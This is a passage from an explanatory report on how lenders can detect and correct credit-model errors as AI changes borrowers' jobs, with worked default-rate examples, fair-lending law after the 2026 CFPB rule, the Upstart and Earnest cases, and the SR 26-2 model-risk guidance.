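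Large samples cause a different problem, because significance tests detect changes too small to matter. If the share of professionals among 100,000 applicants rises from 50% to 51%, a test would easily rule out chance, but the PSI is only 0.0004 and the expected default rate falls only from 4% to 3.96%. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports a similar result for the card payment data that Solozobov used. 190 of 428 characteristics shifted by a statistically significant amount between the first and second halves of the period, but the fraud model showed no consistent loss of accuracy.

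### Signals from existing borrowers

A change can show up among existing borrowers well before they default, often first in their bank accounts. *Falling Behind* (Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao, 2018) studied Chase customers who had both a mortgage and a deposit account at the bank. Among those who defaulted, income dropped over the five months before they were 90 days late.

Savings determined how much warning the bank had. Defaulters with less than $794 in their accounts reduced their mortgage payments in the same month their income fell and defaulted three months later. Those with more used their savings first and defaulted after eight months, although their incomes had fallen by about the same amount, roughly $350 a month. A bank that watches balances as well as payroll deposits can therefore estimate how long a borrower can keep paying.

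Lost income is a better signal about an occupation than about one person. If 10,000 professionals each have a 4% chance of losing their income, as in the earlier example, 400 would be expected to lose it. Of those 400, 120 default, as do 192 of the other 9,600. An alert for every loss of income would come before only 120 of the 312 defaults, and 280 of the 400 alerts would be false alarms.

If the chance of losing income rises to 11%, however, the number of lost salaries increases from 400 to 1,100. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, a bank would need data on only about 220 professionals before the change and 220 after it. To detect the resulting rise in defaults, from 3.1% to 5.1%, it would need data on about 1,600 in each period and would have to wait for the defaults to happen.

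Payroll data do not show whether a lost salary has become more likely to lead to default, for example because job searches take longer. They also cover only borrowers whose salary goes into an account at the lender. A salary that disappears may have moved to another bank, and Ganong and Noel treat account income as a noisy measure of people's finances.

Borrowers may next ask to pause or reduce their payments. These hardship requests can reveal trouble before a borrower misses a payment, and they often include the reason. The closest category in Solozobov's list of early signals is operational data such as complaints and manual reviews, which typically lag by days or weeks. Changes in policy, staffing or season can also move these numbers. For example, requests will rise if a lender advertises a payment holiday, whatever happens to jobs. Comparing accountants with other borrowers in the same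 month removes much of this effect, but hardship requests still miss people who live on their savings without contacting the lender.

Lenders can track first missed payments on every loan. In the Chase data, payments began to fall one or two months after income did, among both the highest-paid and the lowest-paid quarter of defaulters. So some well-paid borrowers kept up their payments for little longer than poorly paid ones, although the sample leaves out people whose savings kept them from defaulting.

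Many borrowers who miss one payment recover. Farrell and colleagues followed borrowers for a year after they were 30 days late. Those who caught up the next month and stayed current had fully regained their income, while those who fell further behind had larger and longer income losses. A rise in first missed payments could therefore come from short gaps between jobs, lasting income losses, or bills that people forgot to pay. A missed payment is much less worrying if the borrower's salary then returns.

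After several months, a lender can compare early delinquency between vintages at the same age. Suppose 0.5% of earlier loans to accountants were seriously late after six months and 2% had defaulted after 24. If 0.75% of a new vintage is late at six months, the lender might forecast that 3% will default by month 24. Unlike the PSI, this comparison can detect concept shift, because it uses actual repayment.

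The forecast assumes that borrowers fall behind on payments at the usual pace. If displaced accountants have enough severance pay and savings to last seven months, the new vintage could still have a delinquency rate of 0.5% at six months and end with 3% in default. Payroll data would have shown the lost salaries in the meantime. If the accountants have less in savings than earlier borrowers did, they could default sooner without defaulting more often, and the forecast would be too high.

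### How many loans a check by occupation needs

The most direct test compares predicted and actual default rates by occupation, region and age once the performance window has ended. It can detect a change that the earlier signals missed, but a single occupation rarely has enough loans for a reliable comparison.

Suppose the model predicts a default rate of 2% for accountants and the true rate has risen to 3%. Among 1,000 loans, the lender would expect 20 defaults at the old rate and 30 at the new one. Chance makes both numbers vary by about 10 in either direction, so 25 defaults would fit either rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the lender needs about:

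n = [(1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / 0.01]² ≈ 1,750 loans

This assumes the old 2% rate is known exactly. If the lender also has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 3,800 loans from each period.

Testing many groups at once requires still more loans. If a lender tests 20 independent groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Reducing the risk in each test to 0.25% keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the number of loans needed in every group.

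| True rate, when the model predicts 2% | Loans needed, one group tested | Loans needed per group, 20 groups tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6,600 | 12,300 |
| 3% | 1,750 | 3,200 |
| 4% | 480 | 860 |
| 7% | 100 | 160 |

If 1% of a lender's borrowers are accountants, it has to make about 175,000 loans to get 1,750 accountants. Testing accountants separately in 20 groups, by five regions and four age groups, would take about 64,000 accountants, or 6.4 million loans, so very few lenders could do it. A rise from 2% to 7% would be easy to detect in a single occupation, but a rise to 2.5% could go unnoticed for years.

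Combining accountants with similar occupations helps only if default rates in those occupations have risen too. Suppose accountants are a quarter of the combined group, and their rate rises to 3% while the others' stays at 2%. The group's rate is then 2.25%. Detecting that increase takes about 25,500 loans, including about 6,400 to accountants, whereas testing accountants alone would take only 1,750.

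The number of defaults matters more than the number of loans. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public datasets of real borrowers, retrains its models based on how many defaults have become known, rather than after a fixed number of loans. A lender with a 3% default rate has to make about 13 times as many loans as one with a 40% rate to observe the same number of defaults. *PaMIR* measures how well models rank applicants when only a few hundred outcomes are known. But it presents applications in random order, so its results don't show how quickly a model would respond to a change in the job market.

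### Explaining a weaker ranking

Once enough defaults have occurred, a fall in the KS statistic can also prompt an investigation. In Wang's method, the validator first checks whether the fall could be due to chance by repeatedly resampling the old and new loans (1,000 times in Wang's simulations) to find a plausible range for it. The validator looks for a cause only if the whole range is worse than the bank's limit, here a 20% decline. In one simulated case, the KS fell by 20.5%, but the range included falls of less than 20%, so the recommended response was more frequent monitoring.

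The two-group lender would be in the same position with 10,000 loans in each period. Its KS falls by 29% when the mix changes, but the plausible range is about 10% to 44%. It would need about 36,000 loans in each period to confirm a fall of more than 20%.

In the simulations, Wang's later steps distinguished a change in borrowers from a worse model. In one case, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, and the KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old loans to match the new borrowers gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained the fall. In another case, the model had become worse at ranking similar borrowers, and the KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting left the KS on the old loans at about 75%, so a change in borrowers explained none of the fall.

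The second case also shows how a classifier could raise a false alarm. To calculate the weights, Wang trained one to tell new borrowers from old ones. The two sets had the same characteristics by design, so the classifier's AUC should have been about 50%, but it was 64.4%. Although Wang considers this close to 50%, a bank could easily mistake it for a real change in applicants.

A check that begins only when a model's ranking power falls will miss a change that leaves the ranking intact, as in the audit of real LendingClub loans by Shoeibi and colleagues. That audit also tested whether the link between each characteristic and default had changed. On the main measure, these links changed about 2.5 times as much between 2013 and 2016 as between random samples from the same year. Under the audit's rules, this result was borderline.

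A second measure, which Shoeibi and colleagues report only as a caveat, gave a ratio of 4.8, so the loans may contain some concept shift that the AUC didn't show. A lender could use the same test to check whether length of employment, for example, has become a weaker sign of repayment. But the test requires loan outcomes, and because it examines one characteristic at a time, it could miss a change that affects only long-serving employees in a few occupations.

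## Recalibrating, retraining and adding information about jobs

A lender that finds an error in its model can adjust the predictions, retrain the model or give it new information about borrowers. These repairs correct different errors. In the two-group example, half the borrowers are professionals, whose default rate has risen from 2% to 7%, and half are other workers, whose rate is still 6%. The table shows what the lender would predict after each of three repairs.

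| | Professionals | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 7% | 6% |
| Old model | 2% | 6% |
| Old model with a new intercept | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Model trained on reweighted old loans | 2% | 6% |
| Model trained on 500 recent loans per group | 7% ± 2.2 | 6% ± 2.1 |

### Changing the intercept

Recalibration changes the PD assigned to each score but keeps borrowers in the same order. In the simplest form, the lender changes only the intercept, b0, which adds the same amount to every borrower's log odds. Here the overall default rate has risen from 4% to 6.5%. Adding about 0.52 to b0 raises every borrower's odds of default by 68% and brings the average PD to 6.5%.

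After recalibration, the average PD is right, but both groups' PDs are wrong. The lender still underestimates professionals' PD, and it now overcharges or rejects other workers, whose PD was correct before. Recalibration works much better for prior shift, as Shoeibi and colleagues showed in their audit of LendingClub loans.

The method needs little data, because the lender estimates only one number. With 2,000 recent loans and a 5% default rate, the margin of error is about one percentage point. A lender that can't wait for those defaults can use an estimate of current conditions, such as Upstart's macro index, but any error in that estimate affects every PD.

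If the lender knows which characteristic's relationship to default has changed, it can re-estimate that coefficient alone. Suppose borrowers like the accountant from the first example now default at 5% instead of 3.1%. The coefficient of −0.5 for a professional occupation should then be zero, which lowers the accountant's score by 14 points. Estimating the new coefficient to within about 0.2 would take roughly 2,000 recent loans to professionals. Unlike a new intercept, the new coefficient changes how borrowers rank against each other.

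### Reweighting old loans

Importance weighting corrects for a changed mix of applicants. The lender gives each old loan a weight equal to the new density of its characteristics divided by the old density:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If professionals fall from 50% to 30% of applicants, each old loan to a professional gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and every other old loan gets 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. With these weights, the old loans have the default rate of the new mix, 4.8%. Retraining on the weighted loans helps when the model is too simple to fit every kind of borrower, because the weights make it fit best for the kinds most common among new applicants.

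The weights can't correct concept shift, because they depend only on x:

w(x) × P_old(x) × P_old(y|x) = P_new(x) × P_old(y|x)

Weighting the old loans to match the new mix of borrowers doesn't change the default rate for borrowers with given characteristics. In the table, the mix hasn't changed, so every weight is 1. Even if the lender gave each professional's loan a weight of 100, the default rate among those loans would still be 2%.

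Large weights also reduce the effective number of loans, which is (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), where w is a loan's weight. If freelance consultants rise from 1% to 20% of applicants, their old loans get a weight of 20 and all others about 0.8, so 100,000 loans carry about as much information as 21,500 equally weighted ones.

### How far back to train

Retraining on recent loans can correct all three kinds of shift, but a short window makes the estimates noisier. Suppose professionals' default rate was 2% for many years and rose to 3% in the latest year with complete outcomes. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, if the lender estimates the current rate from windows of different lengths. This error combines the effects of stale data and chance.

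| Training window | 500 professional loans a year | 5,000 professional loans a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 years | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 5 years | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 10 years | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The large lender should use only the latest year. The small lender does slightly better with two years, even though half of those loans are out of date. But if the rise is temporary and the rate returns to 2%, the small lender's typical error is 1.26 points with the one-year window and 0.23 with the ten-year window.

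A full model has many coefficients to estimate, so it needs more loans than this single rate does. The "latest year" is also at least a year old by the time its outcomes are complete, so a real lender would probably gain less from yearly retraining than Rahman and Tabassum did. Some lenders keep the old loans and give them less weight each year. They still have to choose how fast the weights fall, which again requires guessing how long the change will last.

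### Overlays

An overlay can take effect on the day a committee approves it, long before any defaults. Suppose a lender has 10,000 professional borrowers who owe $15,000 each, and loses 80% of the balance when a borrower defaults. At a PD of 3.1%, it expects to lose $3.7 million in a year. If AI raised the PD to 5%, the expected loss would be $6.0 million.

Risk managers who see a one-in-four chance of that would add about $0.6 million to reserves, and those who see an even chance would add $1.1 million. No loan data can yet show which estimate is right, and banks' experience in 2020 suggests that even a sensible adjustment can be far too small or too large.

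The overlay's effects also depend on where the lender applies it. Using it to increase reserves prepares the lender for losses without changing who gets a loan. If the lender applies it to the approval score instead, it rejects more professionals and can't learn whether they would have repaid. It helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify removing the overlay, such as a year in which payroll deposits show no increase in lost salaries.

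### Adding AI exposure to the model

None of these repairs lets the model identify which accountants are at risk. The most obvious addition is an AI exposure score for each occupation. These scores measure how much of the work AI can speed up or do, but faster work can help or hurt the worker.

Suppose AI halves the time an accountant needs for each client. A firm that can't find more clients needs half as many accountants. If lower fees double the number of clients, the firm needs as many accountants as before, and if the number triples, it has to hire more. The exposure score is the same in all three cases.

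A lender that treats a high score as a sign of higher risk could therefore penalize many borrowers who are doing well. Suppose 30% of exposed borrowers have a PD of 6% because their jobs are less secure, and 70% have a PD of 2% because AI has made them more valuable. Their average PD is 3.2%, almost the same as the 3.1% for other professionals. The score would add almost nothing to the predictions of a model trained on these borrowers, even though AI had changed both groups' risk.

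The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar mixture, with losses among young workers and gains among older ones in the same exposed occupations. The young workers' losses were largest where people hand whole tasks to AI, so a measure of how people use AI might predict income better than a measure of what AI can do.

The best evidence that exposure to AI can improve credit predictions comes from loans to firms. Buchetti and colleagues found that when banks re-ranked exposed firms, the new rankings helped predict later trouble. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on household loans. An exposure score costs little because the indices are public, but lenders would have to clean up job titles, keep occupations current after the loan is made and choose among indices that disagree. For now, exposure is more useful for deciding which borrowers to monitor than for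 setting their interest rates.

### Bank-account data

Cash-flow data from a borrower's bank account show whether a salary still arrives, how much it varies and how long savings would last without it. In Farrell and colleagues' study of Chase customers, savings largely determined how soon borrowers defaulted after their income dropped.

Savings also become more informative when jobs become less secure. Suppose professionals have a 4% chance of losing their income, and 2% of those who keep it default. Among those who lose it, 50% of those with little savings default, compared with 10% of those with a lot. The PDs are then 3.9% for professionals with little savings and 2.3% for those with a lot. If the chance of losing income rises to 11%, the PDs become 7.3% and 2.9%, and the gap grows from 1.6 percentage points to 4.4. A model that uses savings but was trained before the change would still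 rank borrowers usefully, but it would be miscalibrated, predicting 3.9% instead of 7.3% for those with little savings.

PYMNTS's *Agentic Credit Helps Banks See Stability Behind Uneven Income* argues that payroll and transaction data can separate irregular income from real financial trouble. Of the workers it describes, who are paid hourly and earn up to $50,000 a year, 22.7% had an unexpected interruption to household income in the previous year. The article draws on reports PYMNTS produced with payments and staffing companies, and it gives no default rates to show that the data improve lending.

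The argument is still reasonable. Suppose a freelancer receives $3,000, $7,000, $4,000 and $6,000 over four months, spends $4,200 a month and starts with $2,000. The balance never falls below $800 and ends at $5,200, the same as with a steady income of $5,000 a month. A rule that penalized variable deposits would reject the freelancer for no good reason.

Account data also have drawbacks. Lenders need the borrower's permission, and borrowers with several accounts can choose which one to share. A $40,000 severance payment can look like unusually high income. The main drawback is that an accountant whose employer will start layoffs next year has the same deposits today as one whose job is safe.

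### Human review of unusual cases

A credit analyst can use facts that the model lacks, such as news that a local employer is closing its accounting department. Khoei's car loan study offers only uncertain evidence that such judgment helped during the pandemic. A lender that sends 5,000 applications a year to analysts at $30 each spends $150,000. If each default costs it $8,000, the reviews have to prevent about 19 defaults a year to cover their cost.

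Reviewers may also hold outdated beliefs about jobs. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, a 2025 settlement with a student lender, describes underwriters who could override the lender's model until 2018. They relied partly on a theory that certain careers and degrees predict high income, and could give an applicant with a job at a top law firm a better rate than the model recommended.

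According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest had no written policy for these exceptions and did not routinely record them, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. The office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate earlier decisions, which would have made automated lending repeat the underwriters' judgments. Earnest denies the allegations. A lender can avoid many of these problems by limiting reviews to defined cases, recording which fact changed each decision and later comparing defaults among the exceptions with the model's predictions.

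### Approving a few rejected applicants at random

Random test approvals address the problem of selective labels directly. Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants a year in exposed occupations because its model predicts that 7% would default. The lender picks 500 at random and lends each $2,000. About 35 will default if the model is right, and about 15 if the true rate is 3%. In the second case, the margin of error is 1.5 points, which is small enough to rule out 7%.

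At a loss of $1,600 each, 35 defaults would cost the lender $56,000 before counting interest from the other borrowers. If only 15 default, the lender has learned that it can profitably approve the remaining 9,500, which would be worth $475,000 a year at a profit of $50 each. These amounts are invented, and published results from lenders' own tests seem scarce, so it's hard to know how large the gain usually is.

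A random sample of rejected applicants represents all of them, unlike exceptions that loan officers pick. If the lender makes test loans to 5% of them, it can give each loan a weight of 20 when it retrains its model. To limit losses, the lender can approve more people just below the cutoff and fewer far below it, as long as everyone has some chance of approval and the weights reflect the different chances.

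Test loans don't shorten the performance window. People may handle a $2,000 loan differently from a $20,000 one. A borrower who defaults on a test loan also ends up with a damaged credit record. Lenders can limit the harm by keeping the loans small and excluding applicants who clearly can't afford the payments, but they then learn nothing about the applicants they exclude.

### What US law allows

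The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, the main US law on credit discrimination, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. The law does not list occupation or education, but they can be proxies for the characteristics it protects. Some jobs employ mostly women, many colleges have mostly Black or Hispanic students, and a 24-year-old cannot have worked for one employer for 15 years.

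Suppose 40% of a lender's applicants work in exposed office-support jobs, and women make up 80% of this group and 30% of the other applicants. If the lender approves 60% of the exposed group and 80% of the rest, it approves 67% of women and 77% of men, even though it doesn't use sex in its decisions. Lawyers call this a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group. Under the traditional test, such a policy is illegal if it serves no legitimate business need, or if a less discriminatory policy would serve that need equally well. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

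A CFPB final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), changed the federal position in April 2026 by providing that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Lenders still may not design or apply a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favor or disfavor a protected group. A lender that adds a job's AI exposure to its model only to predict default would therefore seem to comply with the federal rule, even if it rejects more women as a result.

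The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws that refer to the effects of an action, and the agency finds no such language in ECOA. It also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and regulations that followed this view for about 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

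The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the rule. Two lawsuits challenge it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington in May. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Boston on October 29.

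Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. But the CFPB's rule covers only ECOA. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a mortgage lender faces a risk that a credit card issuer may not.

By contrast, fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to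 block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. A national lender that stopped testing for disparate impact would take a considerable legal risk.

Special rules govern how lenders use age, which matters here because the employment gap is largest among the young. Under the CFPB's regulation, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants. The lender has to check the system periodically against its own data and adjust it if it no longer predicts risk. A manual penalty for young people in jobs exposed to AI probably wouldn't qualify, because no repayment data would support it yet.

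### Giving reasons for a denial

Changes to a model also make it harder to give rejected applicants the specific reasons that ECOA requires. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest's employees had to choose reasons from a menu that at times left out education variables the model used, and that they chose another reason when the real one was missing. It also alleges that when software failed to produce a reason, employees had to work one out without knowing why the model had rejected the applicant.

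A lender that used AI exposure could face a similar problem. An accountant may not learn much from the sample reason "Type of occupation" if the lender has approved accountants for years and the decisive factor was a new exposure score. Changing occupation to improve the next application is also harder than paying down a card balance.

Even recalibration can turn an approval into a denial. If the lender doubles every applicant's odds of default, the accountant's PD rises from 3.1% to 6.0%, above a 4% limit, though nothing about the accountant has changed. The lender would still have to name the characteristics that lowered the score, such as card use. Those characteristics would better explain why the accountant ranked below other applicants than why the lender denied the application this year.

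### The dispute over Upstart's education data

The longest public dispute about education data concerns Upstart. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, which warned that lenders' use of this data raised serious fair lending concerns and concluded that Upstart charged applicants from colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office also reviewed lenders' use of education data and noted that regulators had long worried about judging applicants by their school.

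Upstart then stopped grouping schools by average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for schools where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. Suppose graduates of such schools earn $50,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $60,000. A school in the first group whose graduates earn $55,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the second group whose graduates earn $66,000.

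In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have a law firm test its model independently. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that any single variable worked as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule out proxies that the model creates by combining variables. Differences in interest rates were too small to be practically significant.

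The tests found substantially lower approval rates for Black applicants. In an earlier report, Relman Colfax explained that it had not adjusted the gap for creditworthiness and that the gap alone did not show a violation. Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide challenge rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Neither result settles the original complaint about schools, because the monitor used a different method and took no position on the 2020 study.

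The monitor, Relman Colfax, also found an alternative model that would have narrowed the approval gap, but it and Upstart could not agree on how accurate such a model has to be. Suppose Upstart's model has an accuracy score of 80.0, with a plausible range of 79 to 81, and the alternative scores 79.4. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because its score falls within that range. Upstart looks at the difference between the two scores, and if that is 0.6 with a margin of error of 0.2, it would reject the alternative as reliably less accurate.

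Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether the alternative is less accurate. But the monitor has a good argument that a difference of 0.6 doesn't matter much to the business. Some lenders don't rebuild a model until its performance has slipped by 5%, so they can hardly call a smaller loss unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a racial gap. In the monitor's tests, the alternative was almost as good as Upstart's model at predicting default. However, Upstart's model also has to predict early repayment, and Upstart argued that its lenders and investors were very sensitive to accuracy.

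Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including a search for fairer models whenever a group's approval rate is below 90% of the comparison group's. In the office-support example, women's approval rate is 87.5% of men's, which would trigger a search. But Upstart planned to use its newest search method mainly when the ratio is below 80%.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model used a cruder measure of schools, scoring applicants partly by the rate at which former students of their college defaulted on federal loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed not to use the variable, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*.

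Both measures of schools also depend on how earlier graduates fared. If AI reduces pay for new graduates in some fields, the average income of a school's graduates could stay high for years afterward.

### Charging for a risk the borrower did not choose

Pricing by AI exposure would charge borrowers, such as an accountant who trained 20 years ago, for a risk they could hardly have foreseen when they chose their jobs. If the lender raised this accountant's PD from 3.1% to 5% and passed on the whole expected loss, the interest rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. On a $10,000 loan over three years at 12%, that would add about $7 to the monthly payment, just when the borrower may need to save more.

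A lender could reply that it already charges for many risks people didn't choose, including young people's short credit histories and payments missed because of illness. If it ignores a real risk, other borrowers pay for the defaults. It may also harm borrowers by lending them more than they can repay.

The strength of this reply depends partly on how many borrowers are exposed. If accountants are 1% of borrowers, spreading their extra losses over everyone adds only about 0.015 percentage points to each interest rate. If 40% of borrowers are exposed, it adds about 0.6 points, and a competitor could attract the safest customers by not charging them the extra amount.

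The reply also holds only if the lender can tell who is at risk. In the earlier example, 70% of exposed borrowers had become safer, so most of the people paying a surcharge on the whole group would not have the added risk. Savings and current income distinguish between borrowers in the same occupation, which makes them a fairer basis for pricing than an exposure score, although they too favor people who already have money. A lender that is unsure about an occupation can also offer shorter loans at the usual rate. The monthly payments would be higher, but the borrower would owe less if they later lost their job.

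## What supervisors expect of banks' credit models

Bank supervisors expect a bank to notice when a credit model needs repair, but they don't tell it how to repair the model. In the United States, the main text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Fed number SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued together on April 17, 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, from April 2011. Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused.

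The guidance does not mention AI's effect on jobs, so a bank has to work out how the general principles apply to borrowers whose incomes AI may be changing.

### The main ideas, applied to a mortgage scorecard

Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets uses one scorecard for all its mortgages. It has 40,000 mortgages to professionals, averaging $300,000 and totaling $12 billion. The scorecard predicts that 0.4% of these borrowers will default each year.

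SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The scorecard qualifies because its developers estimated the points statistically. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, so it seems to exclude a debt-to-income limit, which only divides one number by another and compares the result with a cutoff. But the limit depends on stable income at least as much as the scorecard does.

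The scrutiny a model deserves depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, which can be measured by the size of the loan book, among other things. A model's purpose generally makes it riskier if the bank uses it to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements. The mortgage scorecard is material on both counts. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it and watch for changes that would make it more material.

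A material model can still be a good one. Its inherent risk depends on its complexity, data and assumptions. For these credit models, the critical assumption is that professionals will keep their incomes about as often as they did in the past.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need technical knowledge, independence, and enough standing in the bank. A validator who rightly doubts the scorecard does not provide effective challenge if the mortgage managers can ignore those doubts.

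The parts of validation become useful at different times. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, so reviewers can already question the assumption that incomes are stable. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in clients, products, markets or the relevance of the data have affected the model, and could detect lost salaries within months. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, so it can't be done until borrowers have had time to default.

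The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that uses VantageScore 4.0 as an input should know that the score's developers used credit files from 2014 to 2016. The bank can also compare the scores with defaults on its own loans.

### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) uses slightly different wording, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

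The April guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) but covers other AI models, including machine-learning scorecards. In November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners, mainly for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions but creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). If a bank used an AI agent to read pay slips and passed the results to a scorecard, examiners would use the November framework for the agent and the April guidance for the scorecard.

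Most of this attention goes to AI that banks use themselves. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, relays a Reuters report that examiners now routinely ask banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. A bank could truthfully answer that its mortgage scorecard, an ordinary logistic regression from 2019, involves no AI. The scorecard could still be wrong because AI had changed the borrowers' jobs.

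The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining national banks' credit scoring models and its examiners' handbook on model risk. The new guidance has no section on credit scoring.

### What changed from 2011

The newer guidance keeps much of the older guidance, including effective challenge and the main parts of validation. The table compares the two texts where the change matters for borrowers' incomes. For the older text, it uses the cover letter of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

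| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies such theories, even with inputs based on judgment | Only complex methods, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Banks | All that the Fed supervises, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those above $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and data warrant |
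| Good economic times | Risk estimates can become too optimistic | No specific warning |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model | Rigor matters more than the organization chart |
| Board of directors | Should make sure model risk is within its tolerance | No stated role |

Without the annual review, the bank could discover a problem later. Suppose it reviewed its scorecard in January 2026 and chose a three-year cycle, and professionals started to lose their incomes more often in early 2027. The next review would come in January 2029, while the old guidance would have called for one by January 2028. Good monitoring could reveal the problem sooner under either the old or the new guidance. The annual review was also less demanding than a full validation, since it was meant to determine whether the model was working and the existing checks were sufficient.

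The warning about data from good times applies especially to professional borrowers, because their recent loans come mostly from years of secure jobs or government relief. A careful validator will already know this, but can more easily raise the awkward question with mortgage managers by citing the supervisor's text.

### What a validator would ask

A validator of the mortgage scorecard could start with the points for a professional occupation, checking which years of data the developers used and whether many professionals lost their jobs in any of them. The validator could also check whether the developers recorded that the points depend on job security, or only that the coefficient was statistically significant. A sample from 2015 to 2021 would combine years of secure office work with a pandemic in which job losses were mostly in other occupations.

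The validator would then want to know how many approvals depend on those points. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions among large banks, describes a test that a validator could adapt. The test checks the reasons that lenders give rejected applicants. An analyst replaces the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, scores the application again and checks that the score improves. The analyst changes related values together to keep the application realistic.

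The reverse test would give approved professionals the occupation, income and length of employment of other borrowers. In the first example, changing only the accountant's occupation would have turned an approval into a denial. If the test turned a quarter of professionals' approvals into denials, the bank would know that it relied heavily on job information, but not whether that reliance was a mistake.

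FinRegLab notes that machine-learning models fit their training data more closely than traditional ones, so a change in the data deserves particular care. Banks often limit these models with monotonic constraints, which force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. A bank might require, for example, that a higher income never raises the PD. Such a constraint makes the model easier to explain, but it could also stop a retrained model from learning that some highly paid borrowers had become riskier. In FinRegLab's own example, very low and very high amounts of total credit can both indicate risk, so a constraint could make predictions worse.

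Finally, the validator would ask what else the bank uses the scorecard for. Under SR 26-2, even a sound model can carry high risk if the bank misuses it. A scorecard that still ranks applicants well may be a poor basis for setting reserves, because reserves depend on how many borrowers default.

### From evidence to action

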